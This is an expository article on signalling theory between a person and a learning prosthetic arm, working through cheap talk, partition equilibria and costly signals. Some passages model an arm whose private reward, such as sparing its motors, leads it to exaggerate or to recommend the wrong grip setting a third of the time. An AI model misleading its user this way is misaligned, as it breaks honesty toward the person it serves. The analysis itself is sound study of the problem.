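# When communication improves both parties' rewards: signalling between a human director and a learning machine

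## The director, the learning machine and the claim that both can gain

Signalling theory is the study of how one party's behaviour comes to guide another's. The sender knows something about the world that the receiver, who has to act, doesn't know. A signal (or message) is anything the sender does that the receiver can observe and use to choose an action. Economists, biologists and philosophers have studied such pairs since about 1970, mostly with job applicants, animals or human speakers in mind. The theory applies equally when one of the pair is a person and the other is a machine that learns. It then bears on the practical question of whether the signals between them will last and whether both will be better off for them.

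### A person and a powered arm

A powered artificial arm is one example. Its sensors pick up electrical activity when a person who has lost an arm tenses the muscles that remain. In a conventional arm, a controller turns that activity into motor commands by a fixed formula. The person typically commands one joint at a time and must send a separate signal to step through the joints in a fixed order, such as elbow, wrist, hand. An arm that learns can shorten this process by tracking which joint the person picks in each situation, predicting the next pick, and then suggesting that joint or switching to it unasked. In experiments, people using such arms had to switch joints themselves less often.

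Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, call the person the director and the machine the assistant. The director has a goal and guides the assistant, which serves the director but may have a reward of its own. A reward function assigns a value, usually a number, to each outcome for one party. The assistant's reward might be just the director's approval, or it might also include something private to the machine. Pilarski and colleagues give the example of an arm that has the goal of keeping its motors from overheating or its battery from running out.

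The state θ is what the sender knows, the message m is what it sends, and the action a is what the receiver then does. When the director is the sender, θ is the joint they want to move next, m is a muscle twitch, and a is the joint that the arm activates. When the arm has the information, it becomes the sender, and θ might be whether the hand is about to hit a table, m a buzz, and a the person's decision to stop or keep going. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) writes each party's reward in the general case as a function of state, message and action. Economists call a message cheap talk when it doesn't directly affect either party's reward, binds nobody and can't be checked.

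### The argument for mutual gain

Pilarski and colleagues expect communication between two goal-seeking parties to "improve the lot of both the director and the assistant". They explain why in only a few sentences.

1. A receiver whose goals a signal does not further may ignore it.
2. A sender whose goals the receiver's response does not further will stop sending.
3. Sending has a cost, and the sender has many possible signals to choose from, so it can weigh the cost of each against the outcome it expects for itself and for the partnership.
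4. Signals that last must therefore be ones from which both parties gain. (Pilarski and colleagues leave this step unspoken.)
5. So the sender should vary its signals until it finds the ones that improve matters for both.

Clinic staff can guide the sender's search while they train a patient, much as an instructor who knows both a guide dog and its future owner helps them understand each other.

Five years later, the same six researchers published a revised version, *Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022). They are more cautious about the benefits, calling two-way communication "often beneficial", whereas in the earlier draft they had expected it to help both sides. They also ask both agents to vary their communication, where before they had asked only the sender. That is fairer, since each party sends at some point, but it makes the search harder. A director who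 tries a new muscle pattern while the arm is still relearning the old one can't easily tell which change made the difference. Pilarski and colleagues had already warned that when both sides build up knowledge of each other, experimenters should watch for "maladaptation, oscillation, or divergence".

Neither version contains a proof, or an experiment designed to test these steps. Both review results from artificial limbs that fit the argument, which is weaker support. But researchers in other fields have come to similar conclusions. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* makes the receiver's half of the case for animals, arguing that an animal that keeps losing by responding to signals should develop "sales resistance". This counters an older view of signalling as manipulation, in which the receiver was passive. Philosophers start from the same two decisions. In *Communication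 and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) ask why anyone would send messages and why anyone would attend to them.

### Who is able to stop listening

A party can stop using a signal only if it can change its behaviour. Pilarski and colleagues list five attributes of agency that a director or an assistant may have, each of which affects the signalling.

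The most basic kind of machine is a mechanism, which responds in a fixed way. A conventional prosthetic arm converts muscle activity into movement whether or not the movement is useful, so the person has to do all the adjusting, by learning to produce twitches that the formula handles well. If the assistant adapts over time, the person can teach it what a twitch means. The claim that both sides gain applies to the machine only if it also has a goal, because only then does it have something to gain or lose.

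The remaining two attributes concern how a party models its partner. A director who thinks the arm adapts will signal to teach as well as to command, for instance by producing cleaner muscle patterns during training. A director who thinks the arm has a goal can try to shape its behaviour through approval, but also has reason to wonder whose goal a given buzz serves.

In this way, the two partners build up communicative capital, which consists of shared signals, conventions and predictions. Pilarski and colleagues compare the initial effort to stopping a conversation to define a term, which takes time at first but saves it later. Capital accumulates only if at least one partner can adapt. In a learning arm it consists largely of predictions, since an arm that can forecast the next movement needs less instruction. Pilarski and colleagues also describe communicative capital as compression, in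 which a short token stands for a lot of shared background that the receiver unpacks, sometimes wrongly.

Their oddest example comes from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain as a treatment. Experimenters showed a number to the right half of a patient's brain and asked the patient to say it aloud, which requires the left half. After some time, patients managed this by nodding the right number of times, which let the left half count the nods. Nobody had designed this code, and the speaking half seemed unaware of it. The example shows how signals can arise without a plan, though two halves of one brain have more reason to cooperate than most pairs do.

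Capital makes it harder to decide whether a signal is worth sending. A signal that takes more effort than it repays today can still be worthwhile if it makes later signals easier, so a party that looks only at its immediate reward may give up too early. Mathewson and colleagues see this risk in people, who may disengage from a machine that doesn't seem to learn fast enough. Modelling a learning partner while carrying out a task also adds to their mental load.

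### Two states, two signals, two actions

For example, suppose a robot arm's motors are hot half the time and cool half the time, and only the arm has the temperature reading. The arm sounds one of two tones, and the person then either rests it or carries on. Each party gets a reward of 1 if the person rests the arm when the motors are hot or carries on when they are cool, and 0 otherwise.

Without a signal, the person can only guess. Always resting earns an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and so does always carrying on. With a clear signal, the person matches the state every time, and both parties earn 1.

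The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in his 1969 book *Convention*. One of his examples was Paul Revere's lantern code for the route of a British attack. A sender's rule maps states to messages, and a receiver's rule maps messages to actions. With two states, two messages and two actions, each party has four possible fixed rules, which makes sixteen combinations. The table gives each party's average reward for each combination.

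| The arm's rule | Rest on tone 1, carry on after tone 2 | Rest on tone 2, carry on after tone 1 | Always rest | Always carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone 1 if hot, tone 2 if cool | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tone 2 if hot, tone 1 if cool | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always tone 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always tone 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two combinations earn 1, and these are the game's signalling systems. They differ only in which tone stands for which state, and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) presents them side by side. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) points out that they are also the only strict equilibria, in which a party that changes its strategy alone does worse.

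The combinations that earn 0 show that information alone doesn't produce a gain. The tones there separate hot from cool perfectly, but both parties do worse than they would with no signal because the person reads the code backwards.

In the four combinations in the bottom right corner, the arm sounds the same tone whatever the temperature and the person does the same thing whatever the tone. This is babbling, an equilibrium in which messages carry no useful information and the receiver ignores them. Both parties earn 0.5, and neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, because the person would ignore a clear signal from the arm, and listening to a constant tone wouldn't help the person learn the temperature.

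Changing only the arm's reward, and not the wiring, the tones or the person's reward, can make a perfectly good signal worthless. The arm might, for example, earn 1 whenever the person rests, hot or cool, because its designers rewarded it only for sparing the motors. If the person rests with probability p after tone 1 and q after tone 2, the arm's expected reward is p from the first tone and q from the second, whatever the temperature. If p is larger than q, the arm sounds tone 1 in both states, and the person learns nothing from it. If q is larger, the same happens with tone 2. If p and q are equal, the person responds to both tones alike, so it makes no difference which one sounds. In all three cases the person is back to earning 0.5.

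### What the argument leaves open

The two ways of leaving (ignoring and falling silent) tell us when communication breaks down. They are much less informative about when it succeeds.

Honest signalling can fail even when it would benefit both parties, as an example from Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) shows. A job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks the two equally likely and must give her a demanding or an undemanding job. The employer earns 1 by putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 by putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Sally prefers the demanding job whatever her ability. It is worth 2 to her, while the undemanding job is worth 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low.

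Without useful talk, the employer's best policy is to always offer the undemanding job. The employer then averages 1.5 and Sally averages 0.5. If Sally always told the truth and the employer believed her, the employer would average 2 and Sally 1.5. This shared gain isn't enough to keep Sally honest, because when her ability is low she earns 1 by telling the truth and 2 by claiming high ability. So she lies, the employer stops believing her, and Farrell and Rabin conclude that cheap talk cannot convey her ability.

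This is a problem for the advice to vary signals until both improve. A sender that tries different messages and keeps whatever raises its own reward would discover the lie and ruin a code that had served both sides. Besides mutual gain on average, a stable code requires that the sender have no better message to send in any particular state.

Babbling is a separate difficulty because it passes both tests, and neither party can gain by changing course alone. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when two people with aligned interests share a language, since listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This argument is much weaker for a person and a newly attached arm, because they have no usual meanings to start from unless the designers have built in some signals with an obvious meaning.

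Lasting signals do not necessarily benefit both parties. Each party continues if it would do no better by stopping alone, given what the other is doing, even if it would do better with no signalling at all. Shea and colleagues cite a game with costly messages in which both parties are worse off than they would be without signalling, though neither can do better by changing alone.

A signal that raises the average reward can also lower the reward on particular occasions. Suppose the arm in the two-state example, with its original shared reward, picks the right tone only 80% of the time in either state, and the person would otherwise always carry on. Following the tones earns an average of 0.8 instead of 0.5. On four occasions in ten, the person correctly rests a hot arm and does better than by carrying on. On one in ten, the person rests a cool arm and does worse. A receiver that judged the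 signal by a few unlucky trials might abandon it. The average gain also depends on how common each state is. If the motors were cool nine times in ten, always carrying on would already earn 0.9, and even a flawless signal could add only 0.1. Shea and colleagues report that when one state is much more common, simulated populations often end up pooling, which means sending the same message in different states.

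Good signals may exist without the parties ever finding them. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied two learners who simply repeat what has been rewarded before. An earlier proof had shown that such learners reach a perfect code with two states, two signals and two actions. Hu and colleagues proved that, with more states, the expected reward still rises on average, but the pair can settle permanently on a flawed code, with two signals for one state or one signal for several. One code they describe achieves 80% of the best possible reward. These learners have the easiest version of the problem because, unlike a director and an assistant with motors to protect, they always receive the same reward as each other.

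## What equilibrium theory allows in a single exchange

Economists study a single exchange of one message and one action to work out which codes two parties would keep using once they had found them, and which they would abandon at once. They assume that each party knows the other's strategy, then look for the equilibria. This analysis does not establish whether learners ever reach an equilibrium.

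### Identical interests leave several equilibria standing

Lewis's game can have more than two states, with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, and the same rewards of 1 and 0. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* notes that the signals start out with no intrinsic meaning.

With three equally likely states, the sender and receiver each have 27 fixed rules, which makes 729 combinations. Only six of these are signalling systems, in which both parties earn 1. With babbling, each earns a third on average. In an intermediate kind of equilibrium, the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. The receiver can only guess when it gets the shared signal, and is right half the time, so the average reward is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or two thirds. Using the spare third signal for state 2 would gain the sender nothing unless the receiver started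 answering it with act 2 at the same time.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) shows why it is difficult for two rational parties with the same interests to reason their way out of the bad equilibria, even with only two states. Suppose that the sender tosses a coin to choose between the two perfect codes, which earn equal rewards, and the receiver tosses another to choose how to read the messages. Each party then gets the same average reward whatever it does, so neither has a reason to change. This equilibrium conveys no information, yet it survives the standard tests game theorists use to discard implausible equilibria.

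Gordon and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the messages an order that both parties respect. In the motor example, the arm and the person might both assume that a higher tone never means a cooler motor, which rules out the reversed code. The arm can still either sound the high tone only when hot or always sound the same tone. The first option does better if the person listens and no worse if the person doesn't, so a rational arm would choose it. The person has the same kind of reason to listen.

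The argument requires both a shared ordering and reasoning about which strategies can only help. If the person might read the code backwards, a clear signal can do worse than a constant one. Babbling remains an equilibrium if the two share an ordering but don't reason this way.

The shared ordering has to come from outside the game. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* recounts that Lewis relied on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows certain facts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Two people can have something close to this, but the designers would have to supply it between a person and an arm, for example by making the pitch rise with temperature.

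### A sender that wants a little more

Two parties' interests are seldom identical, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how the degree of difference affects communication. Suppose an arm's overheated motors need to rest for a time θ, between 0 and 1 hour, with all lengths equally likely. Only the arm knows θ. The person chooses the length of the rest, a, and has a loss of (a − θ)², so the person's ideal rest is θ. The arm has its own reward for cool motors, which makes its loss (a − θ − b)². Its ideal rest is longer than the person's by the bias b, which both parties know.

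Full disclosure fails for any b above zero. If the person took every report at face value, the arm would do best by reporting θ + b. If the person corrected for this by subtracting b, the arm would do best by reporting θ + 2b, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that reports can still be meaningful if they are imprecise. If the person recognises only a few claims, spaced well apart, even the smallest available exaggeration may overshoot so far that the arm does better by reporting truthfully.

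Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives an example with four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With b = 3/16, a sender in state 0 loses (3/16)² if it is honest and only (1/16)² if it claims 1/4, so it lies. If b were 1/8 or less, claiming 1/4 would be no better than the truth, and full honesty could last. This is possible because the states are 1/4 apart, whereas a continuous θ has no such gaps.

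The sender can still create gaps by being vague. In every equilibrium of the model, the sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reports only which interval contains θ. Three facts determine the boundaries between the intervals.

1. A receiver who knows only that θ lies between two cuts minimises its expected loss by choosing the midpoint.
2. A sender exactly at a cut must find the messages on either side equally good. If it strictly preferred one, so would a sender just across the cut, who would then switch.
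3. With squared losses, two actions are equally good when they are equally far from the sender's ideal.

Call three neighbouring cuts t₀, t₁ and t₂. The receiver's two actions are (t₀ + t₁)/2 and (t₁ + t₂)/2, and the sender's ideal at the middle cut, t₁ + b, has to lie halfway between them:

t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The arm always has an incentive to overstate, so higher claims must be vaguer.

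If the first interval has length ℓ, the N intervals have total length Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. Two messages are therefore possible only if b is below 1/4, three only if b is below 1/12, and four only if b is below 1/24. When b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling. For example, an arm whose ideal rest is fifteen minutes longer than the person's can tell the person nothing useful about a rest of up to an hour.

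Crawford and Sobel proved that partition equilibria exist for a much wider class of rewards than squared losses. The theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in its proof and replaced the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

### What each side gains when b = 0.1

With a bias of 0.1, or six minutes, equilibrium allows at most two distinct messages. The two intervals have lengths ℓ and ℓ + 0.4, which gives ℓ = 0.3, so the arm in effect sends "short" for any θ below 0.3 and "long" for any θ above it. The person responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. Under babbling, the person would always choose 0.5.

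For a uniform θ, the receiver's expected loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12. Babbling has one interval of length 1, so the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. With the cut at 0.3, the loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or 0.0308. The sender's expected loss always exceeds the receiver's by b², because the receiver's action is right on average and therefore differs from the sender's ideal by b on average. The sender's loss falls from 0.0933 to 0.0408, so each side gains 0.0525.

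The same arithmetic for other biases, using the finest code possible in each case, gives the following.

| Bias b | Most messages | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Each side's gain over babbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 | 0.0225 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0525 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0674 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0800 |

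Most of the benefit comes from the first few messages. Cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the number of messages in the code from two to seven, but raises the gain only from 0.0525 to 0.08. The maximum possible gain from any code is 0.0833.

These figures assume that the pair uses the finest code available, but babbling is also an equilibrium at every value of b. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for the finest code because both sides prefer it before θ is known. Wolitzky describes a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who ask whether a sender in the lowest state would want to prove it. An upward-biased sender that admits to the lowest state is not exaggerating, so the admission has some credibility. With b = 0.1 and θ = 0, the arm's ideal rest is 0.1. Babbling gives it a rest of 0.5 and a loss of 0.16, while proving its state would give it a rest of 0 and a loss of 0.01,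 so it would prefer to prove its state if it could. The two-message code gives it a rest of 0.15 and a loss of 0.0025, which is better than it would get by proving its state. In the uniform case with squared losses, only the finest code passes this test.

### Gaining on average and losing in a particular state

Suppose the motors need a rest of 0.35, or 21 minutes, and the arm's ideal is 0.45. Since 0.35 is above the cut, the arm sends "long" and gets a rest of 0.65, whereas babbling would have given it 0.5. In this case, both parties do worse than if the arm had had no signal to send. The arm's loss is 0.04 instead of 0.0025, and the loss for the person, whose ideal is 0.35, is 0.09 instead of 0.0225.

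The arm does worse than under babbling when θ is between 0.225 and 0.475, a quarter of the time. The person does worse when θ is between 0.3 and 0.575, slightly more than a quarter of the time. Both do worse between 0.3 and 0.475, which is 17.5% of the time.

The arm still has no better message when θ = 0.35. Sending "short" would get it a rest of 0.15, which is further from its ideal than 0.65. It can't do better by staying silent either. If the person treated silence as no information and chose 0.5, the arm would do best to be silent for every θ between 0.225 and 0.475. A person who knew this would infer from silence that θ was in that range and choose about 0.35. Silence would then be a third message, and no equilibrium has three messages when b = 0.1. In equilibrium the person has to respond to silence as if it were one of the two existing messages, or some mixture of them that makes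 silence no more attractive.

That complicates the argument of Pilarski and colleagues, in which a sender that doesn't benefit will stop sending. The receiver can observe that the sender has stopped. Whether the sender appears to benefit also depends on when it judges the code. Crawford and Sobel's ranking of the equilibria applies before the sender learns θ, when it might be choosing a code for all future occasions. A sender that judged the code by the outcome at θ = 0.35 would conclude that signalling hurts it.

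### When more information hurts the sender

Because the example uses squared losses, the sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by a constant for any given b, so better informing the receiver benefits both by the same amount. This need not hold for other rewards.

Farrell and Rabin give a case in which Sally, a job applicant, knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The employer can hire her for task 1, hire her for task 2, or make her a well-paid manager who decides for herself. Hiring her for the right task is worth 5 to the employer and 2 to her. Hiring her for the wrong one is worth −2 to the employer and 1 to her, and the manager's post is worth 3 to each of them. If Sally reveals nothing, the employer makes her a manager and both earn 3. There is also an equilibrium in which her signals fully reveal the right task. The employer then earns 5 and Sally earns 2, which is less than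 she would earn if she could not signal.

This equilibrium survives only if the employer interprets everything Sally might say, including a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin reject it for the same reason they reject babbling, since "no comment" has a plain meaning in a shared language. But a machine can't decline to answer if its designers gave it two lights and no way to leave both off.

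When messages are free, the receiver can always ignore them and take the action it would have taken anyway, so in equilibrium its average reward is never lower than under babbling. The claim that both parties gain from any signalling that lasts is therefore better supported for the receiver than for the sender.

Communication can also benefit both parties when their interests seem completely opposed. The arm that earned a reward whenever the person rested it could convey nothing, because it had the same favourite action in every state. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which the sender again has one fixed aim but has two things to talk about. A seller has two goods and earns 1 if a buyer takes either. Each good's value to the buyer is a random number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. The value to the buyer of walking away is also a random number between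 0 and 1, but only the buyer knows it. The seller can't credibly claim that both goods are excellent, but it can say which is better, since it earns the same from selling either. When it does, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer's expected reward rises from 0.625 to 0.722. Similarly, an arm that earned a reward every time the person accepted a suggested grip could still tell the person which of two grips was better.

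Wolitzky doubts that this kind of honesty is robust. The seller tells the truth about which good is better only because it doesn't care which one it sells. If it earned a slightly larger margin on one of them without the buyer knowing, that would be enough to decide what it says.

### How common informative equilibria are

Examples like these can support almost any conclusion about conflict and communication, depending on who picks them. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) sampled games at random instead. Each game has three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. Eighteen payoffs define a game, one to each party for every combination of state and act, and they drew these from the whole numbers 0 to 99.

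Martínez and Godfrey-Smith needed a measure of common interest that would apply to any such game. Their measure, C, compares the acts in pairs within each state and is the share of these comparisons on which sender and receiver agree about which act is better. Three acts make three pairs, so three states give nine comparisons. *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, their 2015 follow-up paper, gives an example with two disagreements in the first state, none in the second and two in the third, so C is 5/9, or about 0.56. C is 1 when the two rankings are identical in every state and 0 when every ranking is reversed.

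For each of the ten possible values of C, they took 1,500 games and searched each by computer for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carried some information about the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. It was a small minority at the lowest values, though the true shares may be higher because the search method can miss equilibria. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith later simulated evolving populations instead of searching for equilibria, the share of runs that ended in communication followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.999.

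Even at C = 1, the share was below 100%, because in about one in nine games with identical rankings the same act is best in every state, so the receiver can choose it without listening. Separately from C, it also mattered how much each party's best act depends on the state, and this affected the two parties differently. A receiver whose best act is the same in every state has little use for signals, but a sender in that position may still signal usefully, because the receiver wants to match its acts to the states and the two can reach a compromise.

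The strangest result is that a few games had an informative equilibrium at C = 0, where the two parties' rankings are reversed in every state. C doesn't measure how strongly each party cares, which helps explain this. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez built a simplified game of this kind. The sender's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
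| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender uses signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 3, and either signal with equal probability in state 2. The receiver chooses act 1 after signal 1. After signal 2, it chooses act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

After signal 1, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2. The receiver's best act in state 1 is act 3, which gives it 6, but act 3 gives it nothing in state 2. Because the signal leaves the receiver unsure of the state, its expected payoff is only 4 from act 3, compared with 4.67 from act 1. It therefore chooses act 1, which is nearly the best outcome for both parties in state 1, instead of exploiting the signal by choosing act 3.

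The acts in this equilibrium carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58, but neither party gains from it. The sender averages 3 and the receiver 3.33, the same as if the receiver ignored the signals and always chose act 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call the equilibrium very fragile, since the receiver could make that switch without lowering its average reward.

In another game of theirs with reversed rankings, where payoffs range from 0 to 8, both parties do gain a little, the receiver about 0.05 and the sender at least 0.14. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, where one party's gain is always the other's loss. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium of such a game gives the same payoffs as babbling.

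The sampling supports the general claim that more common interest makes informative signalling easier to sustain. It doesn't show how often real pairs can communicate, because eighteen random numbers are not a sample of real partnerships. It also tested only whether signalling was informative, which is a weaker condition than both parties gaining from it.

It can also be hard to check whether communication could help a given partnership. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2024) that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does. This means nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast on large games, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The paper also gives fast methods for computing the sender's best equilibrium when the number of states is small and fixed, or when the receiver has only two actions.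 The second case covers a director and an assistant who choose between resting and carrying on. When there are many states and many actions, advice to vary the signals until both sides improve is much harder to follow, and in some games no such improvement exists.

### Why a receiver keeps listening to a sender that misleads it

In the game with reversed rankings, the receiver acts on a signal that it knows to be ambiguous. It can tolerate outright falsehoods for a similar reason. What matters to it is how likely each state is once the message has arrived. Bayes' rule gives this as

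P(θ | m) = P(m | θ) × P(θ) / P(m)

where P(m | θ) is how often the sender uses the message in state θ, and P(m) is how often it uses it overall. A receiver should act on a message if some action is better, given these probabilities, than what it would otherwise have done. An occasional lie lowers the value of the message without necessarily removing it.

Wolitzky gives an example from Lipnowski and Ravid that can be applied to a robot arm with two grip settings. Each setting is equally likely to be the right one for the task, and only the arm knows which is right. The person can switch to setting 1, switch to setting 2, or leave the arm as it is. The right setting is worth 1/3 to the person, the wrong one −1, and no change 0. Whether or not the setting is right, the arm earns 1 if the person switches to setting 1, 2 if the person switches to setting 2, and 0 if the person makes no change.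 Setting 2 may be worth more to the arm because it is gentler on its motors. The person must be at least 75% sure that a setting is right before switching to it. Without information from the arm, the person is only 50% sure, so they leave the arm as it is and both earn 0.

In the equilibrium that is best for the arm, the arm always recommends setting 2 when setting 2 is right. When setting 1 is right, it recommends setting 1 two thirds of the time and setting 2 the other third. In six typical tasks, it therefore recommends setting 1 twice, truthfully both times, and setting 2 four times, once falsely.

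The person always follows a recommendation of setting 1. A recommendation of setting 2 is true three times in four, so following it has an expected value of 3/4 × 1/3 − 1/4 × 1 = 0. The person therefore does equally well by following or ignoring it, and in this equilibrium follows it half the time. The arm then averages 1 from either recommendation, so it cannot gain by changing its mix of recommendations. The arm's average reward rises from 0 to 1, and the person's from 0 to 0.11.

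The equilibrium depends on the person following recommendations of setting 2 only some of the time. If the person always followed them, the arm would recommend nothing else, and the person would have to start ignoring it. If the person never followed them, the arm would always recommend setting 1, and that recommendation would become uninformative too. The arm would do better still if it could commit in advance to lying no more often than it does in this equilibrium, because the person could then follow every recommendation.

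All of the person's gain comes from the recommendations of setting 1. Recommendations of setting 2 bring no gain on average, so someone who tracked only those would see no reason to keep the arm's advice switched on. The person also has to know roughly how often the arm lies. Equilibrium theory assumes this knowledge, but the owner of a new arm has to learn it.

Wolitzky's doubt about the seller also applies here. The arm earns the same from both recommendations whichever setting is right, but the equilibrium requires it to lie a third of the time in one state and never in the other. The two-message code for rest lengths is more robust because the arm strictly prefers the message it sends everywhere except at the cut.

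That code misleads people too. At θ = 0.35, the message "long" moves the person's choice from 30 minutes to 39, although the motors need only 21. The arm is following the code and gains nothing from the error, but it has only two messages, and this state falls in the range covered by "long". Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that some well-known theories of deception, including the philosopher Brian Skyrms's, classify perfectly cooperative signalling of this general kind as manipulative.

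Martínez and Godfrey-Smith treat a sender of ambiguous signals as perfectly informative about "uncertainty bundles", the mixtures of states that it groups under one message. The receiver can also make bundles, by answering a message with a mixture of acts. In one of their games with C = 0, common interest rose to 0.66 when they recalculated it with the sender's bundles in place of the original states. When they included the receiver's bundles too, the two parties' rankings agreed completely. This agreement is less secure than one built into the rewards, because either party can change its bundles at any time. In the simulation that produced this example, the two populations kept adjusting their mixtures in response to each other and never settled.

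## The effect of cost, repeated talk, reputation and commitment

In the single exchange, messages use no resources, always arrive and don't commit anyone to anything. An arm's buzz uses battery power, and the wearer misses some buzzes. The same person may wear the arm for years, and its makers fix much of its behaviour in software beforehand. Each of these differences changes which codes can last, and not all of them benefit both parties.

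### Silence as a free message

Take the arm whose motors are hot half the time and cool half the time. Suppose the right action is worth v to the arm and each tone costs it c. Without signals the person is right half the time, so the arm averages v/2. If the arm sounds a tone only when hot, and the person rests on hearing it and otherwise carries on, the person is always right and the arm pays for a tone half the time. The arm's gain over no communication is

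(v − c/2) − v/2 = (v − c)/2

which is positive when v > c. An arm that sounds a different tone in each state pays every time, and its gain is

(v − c) − v/2 = v/2 − c

which is positive only when v > 2c. When c is between v/2 and v, the arm benefits from signalling only if it leaves one state unmarked, a choice that simulated agents who pay to send also face.

The person learns as much from silence as from a tone, provided they know the arm would otherwise have sounded one. A survey by Blume, Lai and Lim treats Paul Revere's lantern code this way. The sexton has three messages (no lantern, one lantern and two lanterns), and no lantern means that Revere should go home.

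Even when v is above 2c, the two-tone code may not last. If the person would carry on after hearing nothing, the arm can drop the "cool" tone and save c. The code lasts only if the person would rest after an unexpected silence with a probability between c/v and 1 − c/v.

The arm's average reward also depends on which state it signals by silence. Suppose the motors are hot one time in ten, v is 3 and c is 1. Without signals, the person always carries on and the arm averages 2.7. Sounding a tone only when hot raises this to 2.9. Sounding an "all clear" only when cool lowers it to 2.1, but this code is also an equilibrium. The person takes silence to mean hot, so an arm that skipped the all-clear would save 1 but lose 3. The person gains from this code, while the arm does worse than it would without signalling and still can't gain by falling silent. Pilarski and colleagues expected a sender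 in that position to stop signalling.

The all-clear may still be worth sending because, without it, silence could mean either cool motors or a failure such as a flat battery. If one tone in ten fails to arrive and the two states are equally common, the motors are hot in one out of eleven silences under a "hot only" code. With an all-clear code, a lost tone leads to an unnecessary rest instead of a burnt-out motor.

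Costs can also reduce disclosure when several parties report. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* finds that when interested parties incur a cost to disclose facts to a decision-maker, they typically do not reveal everything. The decision-maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting.

### Costs that make a signal believable

These costs discourage talk without making it more honest. The arm described earlier earns 1 whenever the person rests it, hot or cool, so its tones can't credibly signal its temperature. It sounds a tone in both states if each tone costs it 0.4, and in neither if each costs 1.2.

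A cost helps if it is higher when the message is false. Suppose a request for rest costs the arm 0.2 when its motors are hot and 1.2 when they are cool, because its designers penalise false alarms that a later check exposes. The arm then asks only when its motors are hot, and the person is right every time instead of half the time. The arm's average reward is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, which is more than the 0 it gets if the person always carries on but less than the 1 it gets if the person always rests.

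Michael Spence built his 1973 model of the job market on a cost difference of this kind. Suppose half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Education doesn't change what anyone produces. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached level y\* and 1 to everyone else. If y\* is between 1 and 2, the extra wage of 1 exceeds the cost of education only for the more productive workers, so the credential separates the two groups.

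Whether workers benefit from the credential depends on how many of them are highly productive. With y\* at 1.2, the more productive workers net 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the others get 1. Without credentials, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5, so the credential leaves every worker worse off. Employers break even either way, because they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A productive worker who gave up the credential alone would do worse still, because employers would then pay that worker 1. If only a fifth of workers were highly productive, the average wage would be 1.2, and those workers would gain 0.2 from the credential while the rest lost 0.2.

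A signal that costs every sender the same can also be credible if some senders need the response more than others. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled this in the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after a wounded soldier who gave away his water. A chick is either needy or healthy, and only the chick knows which. Suppose food adds 0.8 to the fitness of a needy chick and 0.3 to that of a healthy one. Giving food lowers the parent's fitness by 0.2, and begging lowers the chick's by 0.3. Because they are related, each counts half of the other's fitness as its own.

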